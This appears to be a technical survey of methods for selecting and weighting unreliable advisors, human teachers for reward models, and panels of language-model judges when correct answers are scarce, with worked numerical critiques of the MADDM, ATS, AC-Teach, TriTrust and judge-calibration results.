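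| Round | Advisor | Draw | Contribution | Price | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.80 | $36.0 | $16 | $20.0 |
| 1 | B | 0.72 | $19.4 | $12 | $7.4 |
| 1 | C | 0.65 | $9.0 | $8 | $1.0 |
| 2 | B | 0.78 | $23.0 | $12 | $11.0 |
| 2 | C | 0.60 | $2.7 | $8 | −$5.3 |
| 3 | C | 0.62 | $5.7 | $8 | −$2.3 |

The lender hires A, who says yes, and the probability of "yes" rises to 79%. In the second round the lender hires B, who says no, and the probability falls to 56%. C isn't worth the price in round three, so the lender answers "yes" after paying $28.

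The formula undervalues A. Following an advisor who is right 80% of the time, instead of tossing a coin, improves the expected result by 0.3 × $200 = $60, but the formula gives $36. The rise in probability already reflects the advisor's reliability, and the factor 2t − 1 discounts for it a second time. At $16, a first opinion would be worth buying from any advisor with an accuracy above 58%.

The formula errs in the opposite direction for B, crediting its answer with $23 when its value of information was zero. Even on the optimistic draw of 0.78, a "no" from B would have left "yes" the more probable answer, and C could not have changed that because its trust of 0.5 adds nothing to the Bayesian vote. The formula counts any change in the probabilities, even one that doesn't change what the lender does. B's answer does add a little to the records of both advisors, but the formula doesn't measure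 that either.

### Wasted fees and missed experts

How often these draws mislead the lender depends on how wide the posterior is. The table shows the chance that an advisor who charges $16 passes the threshold for a first hire, again using only the Bayesian part.

| Record | Posterior | $100 at stake (draw above 0.70) | $500 at stake (draw above 0.59) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | Beta(1, 1) | 30% | 41% |
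| 5 right, 5 wrong | Beta(6, 6) | 8% | 27% |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | Beta(9, 3) | 69% | 89% |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | Beta(51, 51) | under 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | Beta(81, 21) | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a newcomer is the only advisor available for a $100 decision. The lender hires the newcomer 30% of the time. If the newcomer is guessing, each hire wastes $16. If the newcomer is right 95% of the time, an answer is worth $90, but the lender goes without it 70% of the time. When more money is at stake, the lender hires newcomers more readily, so it misses fewer experts but hires more guessers.

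The draw used for hiring can also conflict with the trust used in the vote. An advisor with the record Beta(2, 3) has a trust of 0.4 but draws above 0.70 about 8% of the time. On such a draw, a lender may pay for the advice because the advisor may be good, but the Bayesian vote then counts the advisor's "yes" as evidence for "no" because its trust is below 0.5.

With many newcomers, the lender seldom stops hiring early, because every remaining candidate gets a fresh draw in each round. The weighted part of the vote, which dominates while records are short, also makes newcomers easier to hire. It treats a lone newcomer's answer as certain, so the first one needs a draw of only 0.58 on a $100 decision. If thirty newcomers all charged $16, a lender using the full rule would hire about nine of them for its first decision, paying roughly $145 in fees for a gain of at most $100. With $500 at stake,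 it would hire about 24. These fees are the exploration cost of starting without track records, and the lender learns less from them than usual because it can score the new answers only against its own inferred answer.

### The review update

After every decision, MADDM recalculates all the earlier votes with its current trust values and updates the records to match. It repeats this until the trust values settle. With one pass per decision, 1,000 decisions would require recalculating about 500,000 votes.

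For example, suppose A said yes and B and C said no when all three were new, and the inferred "no" changed each record by a third of a point. Later, A's trust has risen to 0.85, while B and C stand at 0.60. The Bayesian vote now gives "yes" a probability of 72%. The review should undo the old changes, then add 0.43 of a right answer to A's record and 0.43 of a wrong answer to each of B's and C's records.

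The pseudocode in the MADDM paper has no step that removes the old credit. Without that step, each pass would count the same evidence again. Five passes over a single two-to-one split among new advisors would raise trust in the majority to 0.80 instead of 0.57, as if the same split had occurred on five different questions.

In his thesis, Guo settles the point by removing a decision's last update before adding the new one. However, his pseudocode recalculates the vote before removing the old update, so the trust values used in the vote still include it and the decision helps to confirm itself. In the same example, repeated passes would raise the majority's trust from 0.57 to about 0.60 without any new evidence. Removing the old update before recalculating the vote would keep trust at 0.57.

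The stopping rule has a flaw in both versions. The loop ends when the sum of the signed changes in trust is no larger than a small positive threshold. If trust in two advisors rises by 0.1 each and trust in two others falls by 0.1 each, the sum is zero and the loop ends, even though the trust values are still changing. The loop also ends whenever the falls outweigh the rises, because the sum is then negative. The pseudocode also overwrites the old trust values before each recalculated vote, so the sum covers only the last decision in a pass. Adding up the absolute changes over a whole pass would fix both problems, and the program that produced the published results may have done so.

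Guo and colleagues didn't test MADDM without the review, so their experiments can't show how much it contributes.

### Advisors who answer alone

Small decisions often justify only one opinion. As in MTIRL, an advisor who answers alone then gains trust without confirmation. If U is the uncertainty of the advisor's record, the mixture of the two votes gives

probability of the advisor's answer = (1 − U) · trust + U.

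This is above 0.5 whenever trust is at least 0.5, so the inferred answer is always the advisor's own in that case. When U is 0.2, even an advisor with a trust of 0.38 has its answer confirmed by that same answer.

Suppose a new advisor answers ten small questions alone, by guessing. Trust in the advisor rises from 0.5 to 0.90, and the chance of clearing the bar for a $16 fee on a $100 decision rises from 30% to 96%. The review update doesn't help, because recalculating a vote with only one voter gives the same answer.

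An advisor should get no credit for a lone answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, an advisor who errs equally often on both says yes half the time whatever its accuracy, so the answer is no evidence of accuracy. The EM algorithm is consistent with this on average, because it splits the credit in a way that leaves the advisor's mean unchanged. MADDM could skip the update when only one advisor has answered. More generally, it could score each advisor against the answer inferred from the others, so that an advisor's own vote doesn't affect whether it is judged right. Even then, two advisors who make the same mistakes would confirm each other.

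### The simulations

Guo and colleagues found no standard test for this problem, so they simulated one. Each run had 1,000 decisions and 30 advisors, and they repeated every setting 100 times. Gains and losses each had a mean and standard deviation of $100 in the first environment and $500 in the second. They varied the advisors' average accuracy from 0.51 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the pool often included advisors who were wrong most of the time. An advisor's price averaged $20 times their accuracy, with a standard deviation of $10, so better advisors tended to charge more.

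MADDM had three competitors:

- The fixed-number method hired five advisors for every decision. Guo and colleagues had tried every number from one to ten, and five did best.
- The budget method spent up to 10% of the sum of gain and loss on each decision, the best of five percentages.
- Random voting hired three advisors at random and took the majority's answer.

The first two used EM to infer the answers and ranked advisors by price divided by (trust − 0.5). To explore, they used ε-greedy, which picks an advisor at random 10% of the time and the best-ranked one otherwise. ε-greedy worked better than Thompson sampling in these methods. Guo and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling explores more at the start, and that without ground truth some of that exploration produces wrong feedback. So the case for Thompson sampling is weaker when no one checks the answers. MADDM uses Thompson sampling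 partly because the hiring formula can convert a draw into dollars.

The table gives the average total utility and its standard deviation. For the last two columns, every method except random voting consulted all thirty advisors on the first ten decisions.

| Method | $100 decisions | $500 decisions | $100, everyone asked first | $500, everyone asked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADDM | 5.19 ± 7.68 | 42.69 ± 27.38 | 7.09 ± 4.43 | 44.97 ± 22.84 |
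| Fixed number | 3.76 ± 5.95 | 30.89 ± 33.03 | 5.15 ± 4.32 | 38.89 ± 24.11 |
| Budget | 2.85 ± 7.51 | 35.46 ± 28.11 | 6.26 ± 4.79 | 37.58 ± 22.68 |
| Random voting | 3.27 ± 2.84 | 34.16 ± 16.31 | 3.24 ± 2.93 | 34.14 ± 16.20 |

The paper doesn't state a unit for its scores, but tens of thousands of dollars per run would fit. In that unit, random voting's two standard results imply fees of about $45 per decision, since the stakes are five times as high in the second environment while the fees stay the same. This matches the roughly $45 that three advisors with an average accuracy of 75% charge. Perfect answers with no fees would then score around 10 in the first environment and 50 in the second, and MADDM reached about half of that in the first and 85% in the second.

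MADDM had the highest average in all four columns. It beat the best competitor by 38% and 20% in the standard versions, and by 13% and 16% when everyone answered first. It also had the largest standard deviation in the first environment, larger than its average, so a lender using it there would have risked a poor result.

Guo and colleagues compared MADDM with each competitor at each of the 50 accuracy levels in each column, and found a significant difference in 527 of 600 tests. Some of those differences may favor random voting, which did better than MADDM at low accuracy. The comparison is fairly generous to the competitors, because the researchers tuned the competitors' settings on the simulations, while MADDM had no settings to tune. But we can't tell from it which part of MADDM was responsible for the differences, since the competitors both hired advisors and inferred answers differently.

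All the advisors in these tests made independent errors at a fixed rate. Guo notes in the thesis that this leaves out advisors with correlated errors, questions of varying difficulty, and decisions where one answer is much more common than the other. A later experiment in the thesis partly addresses the first two by testing a version of the vote, without the hiring, on programs that classify handwritten digits. With two possible answers, about five fairly inaccurate programs per picture and no ground truth, the vote was right 89% of the time, compared with 75% for a weighted vote and 63% for a Bayesian vote, both using ordinary Beta records. With ten possible answers, all three were right about 66% or 67% of the time. Guo attributes the smaller advantage on real data to correlated errors and to pictures of unequal difficulty.

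### Asking everyone first

Asking all thirty advisors at the start makes the records more reliable. If advisors are right 60% of the time on average, a majority of thirty is right about 86% of the time, compared with 65% for a majority of three. Guo and colleagues tried different lengths for this initial period, from 1 to 15 decisions, and ten worked best for all three methods that keep trust records.

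Asking everyone raised MADDM's average by 37% in the first environment but only 5% in the second. The hiring rule probably explains most of the difference. With $500 at stake, MADDM already hires most of the newcomers on its first decision, so asking everyone changes little.

The budget method gained the most in the first environment, where its score more than doubled. Its average budget there was about $20, enough for one typical advisor, so many of its answers must have come from advisors who answered alone. EM can't learn anyone's accuracy from such answers, but it could learn from ten decisions with thirty opinions each, and most of MADDM's lead over the budget method disappeared.

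Asking all thirty advisors costs about $450 per decision when their average accuracy is 75%, or $4,500 for the first ten decisions. When their average accuracy is 95%, the first ten cost about $5,700, and the lender gains little because nearly any advisor would have been good enough. Guo and colleagues found that the standard versions did better when advisors were good. They still recommend asking everyone first, since the lender doesn't know beforehand how good the advisors are.

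### Why random voting can win

When average accuracy was low, random voting beat the other three standard methods. Guo and colleagues explain that bad advisors can mislead any method that keeps trust records. Once a few of them agree and gain trust, they determine the inferred answers, which further raises trust in them and lowers trust in the good advisors. Random voting keeps no records, so it neither improves nor gets worse with experience.

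The link between price and quality in these simulations probably adds to the problem. Among newcomers with equal draws, MADDM hires the cheapest, and cheap advisors are worse on average. An advisor who charges $10 less than average is about 13 percentage points less accurate, so if average accuracy is 55%, that advisor is right only 42% of the time. A lender who hires the cheapest advisors first may therefore start with a group that is mostly worse than chance, even when most advisors are better than chance. Asking everyone first removes this bias, but the advice is still poor if the pool is very weak. When average accuracy is 51%, a majority vote of thirty advisors is right only about 54% of the time.

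Random voting was not necessarily worth using even where it won. Three advisors with an average accuracy of 51% charge about $31 together, but their majority vote improves the expected result of a $100 decision by only about $3. At that accuracy, a lender in the first environment would do best to hire nobody and toss a coin.

### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra (2020) give a partial answer to whether a better algorithm could avoid these failures without ever seeing a correct answer. In *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection*, they study a related problem in which the sources stand in a fixed order, like a quick medical test followed by slower and more expensive ones. Anyone who uses a later source also pays for all the earlier ones, and the algorithm has to find the source at which to stop.

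The algorithm keeps a Beta record of how often each pair of sources disagrees, instead of a record for each source. Anyone can observe disagreements without knowing the ground truth. In each round, the algorithm draws a disagreement rate for each pair from its record. It stops at the first source for which every later source would add more to the price than the drawn disagreement between the two could be worth. Disagreement limits the value of a later source because its error rate can't be lower than the first source's by more than the rate at which the two disagree.

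Suppose gain and loss are $100 each, so avoiding an error is worth $200, and a second source costs $16 more. If the two sources disagree on 5% of questions, the second can save at most $10 per question, and the lender should stop at the first. If they disagree on 20%, the second would save $40 per question if it were right every time they differ, but nothing if it were right only half of those times, and the disagreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

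Verma and others proved in earlier work that a cleverer algorithm can't close this gap. An algorithm can learn the best source only if each source after the best one costs more, in extra fees, than its disagreement with the best one could be worth. They also proved that, when this condition holds, their algorithm's regret is near the lowest possible. MADDM tries to learn more from the same kind of data, which it can do only by assuming that errors are independent and that most advisors are better than chance.

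### Checked questions

The lender can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by occasionally asking a question whose answer is known. Guo and colleagues mention this remedy and two others, adding several advisors of known high accuracy and using prior information about the advisors. They tested none of the three because their problem rules out such knowledge.

The lender can find out whether the wrong group of advisors has taken over with a handful of checks. Suppose the inferred answers are right 80% of the time if the good advisors are in charge and 20% if the bad ones are. Each check that confirms the inferred answer multiplies the odds that the good advisors are in charge by 4, so three such checks multiply them by 4³, or 64.

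Measuring each advisor separately takes more checks, which are questions with known answers. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked how many of a worker's questions should be checks when the total is fixed. Using more checks gives a better estimate of the worker but leaves fewer answers to the questions whose answers are unknown. If the checks alone determine the worker's score, the best number is roughly the square root of the total. For a worker who answers 100 questions, their formulas give 9 checks if workers differ only in bias, 12 if they differ only in how much their answers scatter, and 15 if they differ in both.

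A system that also learns from the unchecked answers, as MADDM does, needs fewer checks. With 1,000 unchecked questions and 1,000 workers who differ only in bias, the formula gives 3 checks instead of 9. But Liu and colleagues warn that this method may perform poorly when its model of the workers is wrong, and that relying on the checks alone is then safer. They derived these numbers for estimates of quantities such as prices, so the numbers are only a guide for yes-or-no answers.

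Other research gives similar orders of magnitude. In tests of *CDAS* (2012), a system for crowdsourced data analysis, estimates of workers' accuracy were stable once the system checked more than 10% of their answers. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023), the algorithm decides when to request the correct answer. If one expert is better than the rest on average, the number of answers it needs is roughly the square root of the number of rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 decisions. In harder cases it requests more, enough to keep the best possible guarantee on regret.

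*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends checking workers on questions with certain answers, since a wrong answer to a debatable question doesn't show carelessness. The checked questions should also match the rest in format and mix of topics. The paper suggests a pool of a few tens to a hundred, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers can recognize and flag checked questions that keep recurring from a small pool.

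A lender who adds checks to MADDM should keep their results in a separate record. For example, the guessing newcomer's trust reached 0.90 after ten lone answers. If the lender then checks ten answers, finds five right and adds these results to the same record, trust falls only to 0.70, and the newcomer still clears the bar for a $16 fee on a $100 decision about half the time. In a separate record, the ten checks would give Beta(6, 6), a trust of 0.5 and an 8% chance of clearing the bar.

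The lender could also use checks instead of asking every advisor about the first real decisions. For the same $4,500 in fees, it could ask each of the thirty advisors ten questions with known answers before making any real decisions. An advisor who is right 90% of the time would have only a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer right, and one who is right 30% of the time would have a 1% chance of getting seven or more right.

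## Choosing among teachers in reward learning

Developers often train an AI system with a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. These people, called teachers, differ in accuracy and in how much they charge. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) point out that most systems treat all the answers as if they came from one teacher, even though annotators and researchers on three major projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

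### Accuracy depends on the question

The usual model of a teacher is the Boltzmann model. If items i and j have true values U(i) and U(j), the teacher prefers i with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β · [U(i) − U(j)])).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better item. A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake. The table shows how often three teachers pick the better item.

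| Gap in value | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A Beta record leaves out the reward gap between the options in each pair, so it can rank teachers in the wrong order. Suppose teacher A has β = 2 and judges 100 close pairs with a gap of 0.5, while teacher B has β = 1 and judges 100 easy pairs with a gap of 2. A gets about 73 right and B about 88. From a uniform prior, their records become Beta(74, 28) and Beta(89, 13), and Thompson sampling will choose B more than 99% of the time, although A would be more accurate than B on any given pair. This can easily happen if the system saves its best teacher for the hard questions.

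In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of a right answer are β times the gap, so A's vote should count twice as much as B's on any pair.

Some recent methods still leave out difficulty. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid and Skene's method to people who compare language-model outputs and judge the first better, the second better, or the two tied. Their model assumes that each person's chance of error is the same on all pairs with the same true answer. They argue that the resulting scores don't penalize someone who judged many ambiguous pairs, because the method infers the true preferences at the same time, but A would still score below B unless the method classed the close pairs as ties.

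The Boltzmann model has a similar gap because it doesn't account for a teacher who judges code well but poetry poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistics, notes that many methods for selecting teachers assume constant expertise.

### When a mistake is informative

The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose the system knows that restaurant X is better than restaurant Y, but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. A perfectly rational teacher picks X in both cases, so the system learns nothing about the gap from the answer. A teacher with β = 1 picks Y 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% of the time if it is 3. One vote for Y therefore multiplies the odds that the gap is 1 by 5.7.

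*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) turned this into a selection rule. For each teacher, the algorithm calculates the expected error in its beliefs after one more answer from that teacher, then asks the teacher for whom this error is smallest. When the algorithm doesn't know which item is better, the most rational teacher is usually the best choice. Once it is fairly sure of the order, a teacher with β around 1 can be more informative.

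They tested the rule with 21 simulated teachers, whose β ran from 0 to 4, and restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Over 100 questions, a learner using the rule learned the weights of these features better than learners that always asked the most rational teacher, asked a random one, or always asked one with β = 1. As expected, it moved to less rational teachers as its beliefs narrowed.

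The rule requires every teacher's β in advance. It also depends on teachers making more mistakes when items are close. If a teacher is careless and errs on 20% of pairs regardless of how close the items are, the system would be wrong to infer the size of the gap from those mistakes.

### The hidden utility bandit

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm only learns, but a working system also has to decide when to stop asking teachers and use what it knows. Freedman and colleagues formalized this choice as the hidden utility bandit, in which the system receives the value of each item but never observes that value.

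Their main example is a program that recommends AI conferences to a student. Each day it either recommends a conference, and the student reads a paper from it, or asks a professor which of two types of paper is more relevant. The formal problem is a POMDP with these parts:

- The state is the relevance of each type of paper and the mix of types at each conference. It is hidden and never changes.
- The actions are recommending a particular conference and asking a particular professor.
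- The observation is the type of paper the student gets, or the professor's preference between two randomly chosen types.
- The reward is the paper's relevance after a recommendation, and minus the professor's fee after a question.

In this example the professors charge nothing, but each question uses up a day on which the student could have read a paper.

| Conference | Application papers | Benchmark papers | Theory papers | Average relevance | Average if application papers were worth 6 |
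| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers had a relevance of only 6, the order of the three types would be the same, but ICML would be the best conference. The program therefore has to learn how much the relevances differ as well as their order.

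The three professors have β = 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues note that the second can sometimes be more informative than the third, for the reason Barnett and colleagues found. With these numbers the advantage is only theoretical. The second professor prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3, and 50.25% if it is 1. Even after 10,000 answers, the standard deviation of the observed share would be half a percentage point, as large as the difference between those two rates.

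The solution method, active teacher selection (ATS), uses an approximate POMDP solver to decide each day whether to ask a teacher and which teacher to ask. The solver draws possible states from the program's current beliefs, simulates what would follow from each action, and values the end of each simulation as if the program would keep recommending the conference that looked best at that point.

The solver treats each β as known. To estimate it, the system can use a pair for which it already knows the better item. If a teacher picks the worse item with frequency P, then

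β × gap = ln(1/P − 1).

Two teachers who are wrong 27% and 12% of the time on the same pair have values of 0.99 and 1.99, so the second is twice as rational, whatever the gap. Freedman and colleagues tested the estimate on simulated teachers with β = 0.01 and β = 1, scaling the results so that the higher estimate was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider accurate. But because the scaling fixes the higher estimate, the error is mainly in the estimate for the nearly random teacher, which was typically off by 0.25 or more.

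They ran ATS on 20 versions of the conference task, 25 times each, for 1,000 days. The other methods spent the first 50, 100 or 200 days choosing at random between recommending a conference and asking the second professor, then settled on the conference that looked best. ATS earned the most relevance, discounted by 1% per day. Two features of the test favored it. Under that discount, the first 200 days carry 87% of the total weight, so a long trial period greatly lowers a method's score. And the second professor, with β = 0.01, is almost useless, since even application papers would beat theory papers in only 51.7% of the answers. Comparing ATS with a method that always asked the third professor would have been a better test.

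When ATS could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time, it recommended all three conferences about equally often. This supports letting ATS choose the teacher, at least when two of the three professors know almost nothing. When the researchers added fees and raised them, ATS asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

A second experiment simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, with costs based on prices of $1.20, $42 and $62. ATS identified the better of two vaccines with few tests. However, a program that never tested anybody and chose at random among the two vaccines and no vaccine scored slightly higher on the measure ATS was designed to maximize. An exact planner with a correct model does at least as well on average as any simple policy it could have followed,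 so the approximation was probably poor in this problem, which had five times as many states.

### Sticking with a teacher

*AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) had already used posterior sampling to choose among teachers in robot control, where exact planning is infeasible. The teachers were programs that suggested the robot's next movement, and each might be able to do only part of the task, such as picking up a cube or putting it down in the right place. Unlike the conference program, the robot received a visible reward from the task.

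AC-Teach keeps no record for each teacher. It trains a critic, a neural network that estimates how much future reward a movement will bring in the current situation. Switching off random parts of the network gives a slightly different estimate each time, and the method treats each of these as a draw from a posterior. At every step:

1. Each teacher suggests a movement, and so does the robot's own partly trained program.
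2. AC-Teach draws one version of the critic and finds the suggestion with the highest value.
3. If that suggestion comes from a different teacher than the last movement did, AC-Teach estimates the probability that switching is an improvement. It switches only if this is at least 0.6 × 0.99^t, where t counts the steps since the last switch.

The third step is the commitment rule. It matters because two teachers' plans can each work alone but fail when the robot mixes them. In one test, one teacher steered towards the midpoint between two corners of a square, and another steered away from it towards a corner. A robot that made a fresh choice at every step could go back and forth between them without finding out where either plan led. If the teachers looked equally good, the robot would have only a 0.2% chance of following the same one for ten steps in a row. Under the commitment rule, it would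 stay with its first choice for about 19 steps, until the threshold fell below one half. A lender doesn't have this problem, because each loan is a separate decision.

In the tests, AC-Teach generally learned faster and performed better in the end than the other methods. When its only teacher was a noisy one for picking up the cube, it performed nearly as well as a noisy teacher for the whole task. None of the other methods learned the task under that condition. Removing the commitment rule hurt AC-Teach's performance on two robot-arm tasks but made no difference on the path-following task. Kurenkov and colleagues suggest that commitment helps where a wrong movement can push the cube out of reach.

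They also added a teacher that always steered away from the goal. AC-Teach soon learned to ignore it and follow the good one.

### Trust with a sign

A teacher who always picks the worse of two items still reveals the better one, so ignoring that teacher wastes information. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces β with a trust value α that can be negative. With α = −1 and a reward gap of 2 between the items, the model gives the teacher an 88% chance of picking the worse item, so the teacher's choice counts as evidence for the other one.

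Their method, TriTrust, learns the trust values together with a neural network that scores stretches of robot behaviour. After each comparison of i with j, it changes the teacher's α in proportion to

(answer − predicted probability of i) × estimated gap,

where the answer is 1 if the teacher preferred i and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimated gap is 2 and α is 0, so the predicted probability is 0.5. Choosing i pushes α up by 1 unit, and choosing j pushes it down by 1. A teacher who consistently disagrees with the estimated rewards ends up below zero. For a teacher who answers at random, the pushes cancel out. If such a teacher's α has drifted up to 0.5, the average push is −0.46, back towards zero.

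The estimated rewards may have the wrong sign, which would make a robot do the opposite of its task. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, as is usual when the data don't include correct answers. TriTrust settles the sign by giving all teachers the same positive trust at the start and using a network that initially scores every behaviour as zero. The first update is then close to an unweighted vote, so the rewards start to move in the direction that most of the consistent teachers support. Trust in those teachers then rises, and trust in the teachers who oppose them falls below zero.

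If the network starts with large random scores instead, it ranks behaviours before any teacher has answered, and the trust values may adapt to that arbitrary ranking. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two starts in 200 simulations for each of three groups of teachers.

| Teachers | Right sign, zero start | Right sign, large random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
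| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The large start exaggerates the danger. With starting scores up to about the size an ordinary network would produce, at least 92% of runs still found the right sign when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones. In a further test with every possible mix of ten teachers, runs that started from zero found the right sign about 99% of the time under the same condition, even though many of the other teachers could be answering at random. When reversed teachers were in the majority, these runs learned the reversed reward, so the method depends on reliable teachers outnumbering reversed ones.

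In the robot experiments, three reliable teachers and one reversed teacher each judged different pairs. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot given the true reward. The best of the three competing methods succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust, and the other two had success rates near zero. On a simulated running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best competing method scored 570. The differences were smaller when a random teacher replaced the reversed one.

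Two of the competing methods were designed for scattered wrong labels and the third for error-free labels, so they were weak baselines for handling a teacher who is always wrong. The comparison also lacks a version of TriTrust whose trust values can't fall below zero, which would show how much inverting a bad teacher's answers helps beyond ignoring them. A walking task gives some indirect evidence. With 500 comparisons, the score was 533 with two reliable teachers, two random and one reversed, and 263 when a random teacher replaced the reversed one. Over four such pairs of groups, having the reversed teacher instead of a random one raised the score by an average of 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000. Each score averages only five runs, but it makes sense that inverting a bad teacher's answers helps most when answers are scarce.

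### Inverting or ignoring a bad teacher

Real crowds may contain few teachers whose answers are worth reversing. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimated a signed reliability for each of 4,091 workers who had judged which of two faces was older. Their method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for a model that treated all workers alike. The data set's creators had already removed workers who failed check questions. On a smaller data set about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.59% and 68.04%. Crowd-BT, an older model that gives each worker a fixed probability of reversing the answer, did slightly better there, at 70.02%. The signed method clearly beat the model that treated workers alike only when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers and saboteurs, up to 44% of all workers.

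Those saboteurs never changed their behaviour, but a real one might, as *A two-level solution to fight against dishonest opinions in recommendation-based trust systems* (2020) warns. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a camouflage attack, in which advisors build a good record and then exploit it, as dishonest traders do. If a system inverts the answers of advisors it distrusts, a saboteur can do the reverse by lying until its trust is negative and then telling the truth. The early lies help the system, but it then counts every true answer as evidence for the wrong item.

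Suppose two honest teachers pick the better item 80% and 70% of the time, and a third has picked the worse one 90% of the time. If all pairs are equally difficult and the teachers' errors are independent, the system produces the following results.

| What the system does | Third teacher keeps lying | Third teacher starts telling the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the third teacher | 80% right | 80% right |
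| Inverts the third teacher | 90% right | 56% right |

Inverting the teacher's answers gains 10 percentage points if nothing changes and loses 24 if the teacher switches, so it helps on average only while the chance of a switch is below about 30%. Ignoring the teacher removes any reason to switch, because the answers then have no effect.

TriTrust would adjust slowly to a change in a teacher's honesty, since it has one trust value for all of the teacher's answers, old and new. In one of its simulations, a teacher who reversed half of the answers ended up with a trust value near zero, but a teacher who lies first and tells the truth later would do damage before the trust value adjusted.

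Inverting a teacher's answers is safest when the cause of the errors is stable and the teacher has nothing to gain from the outcome, for example when the teacher has misread which end of a rating scale is best, though asking the teacher to reread the instructions may be simpler. It is better to ignore a teacher with a stake in the outcome, unless the system can keep testing whether the teacher is still lying. Questions with known answers are a quick way to test this. If the system thinks there is a 5% chance that the third teacher has switched to telling the truth, one correct answer raises that chance to about 34%, which is enough reason to stop inverting.

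## Panels of AI judges

Developers often have language models grade other models' answers, usually by showing a judge two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They measure the judges on questions with known answers, but human labels are expensive, so they can label only a small share of the questions. When a person labels a pair that forty judges have already compared, though, the label adds a result to all forty track records, whereas a lender's check on one advisor adds to only one.

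### Keeping the best judges or all of them

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether a developer should use only the most accurate judges or the whole panel. Each judge's record starts at Beta(1, 1) and is updated on the labeled pairs, and its vote has the log-odds weight ln(α/β). For example, a judge that is right on 140 of 175 pairs gets a weight of 1.37, and one that is right on 95 gets 0.17. A selected panel contains the three, five or ten judges with the highest posterior means.

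Li built the records from half of each data set and tested the panels on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. The table shows two of the four data sets. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability the panel gave to the right answer), so it penalizes misplaced confidence. Lower is better, and a panel that always gave 50% would score 0.69.

| Panel | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench log loss | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss |
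| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All judges, plain majority | 70.4% | 0.568 | 90.2% | 0.348 |
| All judges, Beta weights | 73.9% | 1.224 | 93.6% | 0.411 |
| Best three, Beta weights | 80.3% | 0.501 | 95.7% | 0.200 |
| Best five, Beta weights | 79.3% | 0.589 | 95.9% | 0.214 |
| Best ten, Beta weights | 78.5% | 0.801 | 95.8% | 0.257 |

The small panels do better on both measures. On JudgeBench, the full panel's probabilities score worse than a constant 50% would, although the panel picks the better answer 74% of the time. The log-odds rule treats the 38 judges as independent, so if each were right 70% of the time and they split 25 to 13, the rule would give odds of about 26,000 to 1 for the majority's answer.

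Li's remedy is to calibrate the panel's probability p after the vote, using the same labeled pairs. The new probability has log-odds

a · ln p + b · ln(1 − p) + c,

where a, b and c are the numbers that best fit the labels. With this step, the ranking of the panels reverses.

| Data set | Pairs | Judges | Calibrated log loss, best five | Calibrated log loss, all judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
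| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel also beat the best three judges on all four data sets and the best ten on three of them. Li concludes that developers should not discard judges for low accuracy alone, because even a weak judge's disagreement can show that a pair is hard.

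These calibrated losses are suspiciously low. A loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. Calibration also raised accuracy on JudgeBench to about 100%, even for the plain majority vote, which had been only 70% accurate. But Li reports that calibration hardly changed the order of the panel's scores. A calibration curve that preserves the order can only move the cut-off between the two answers. That can't raise accuracy from 70% to 100% unless the scores already perfectly separate pairs with different correct labels, or nearly every pair has the same correct label.

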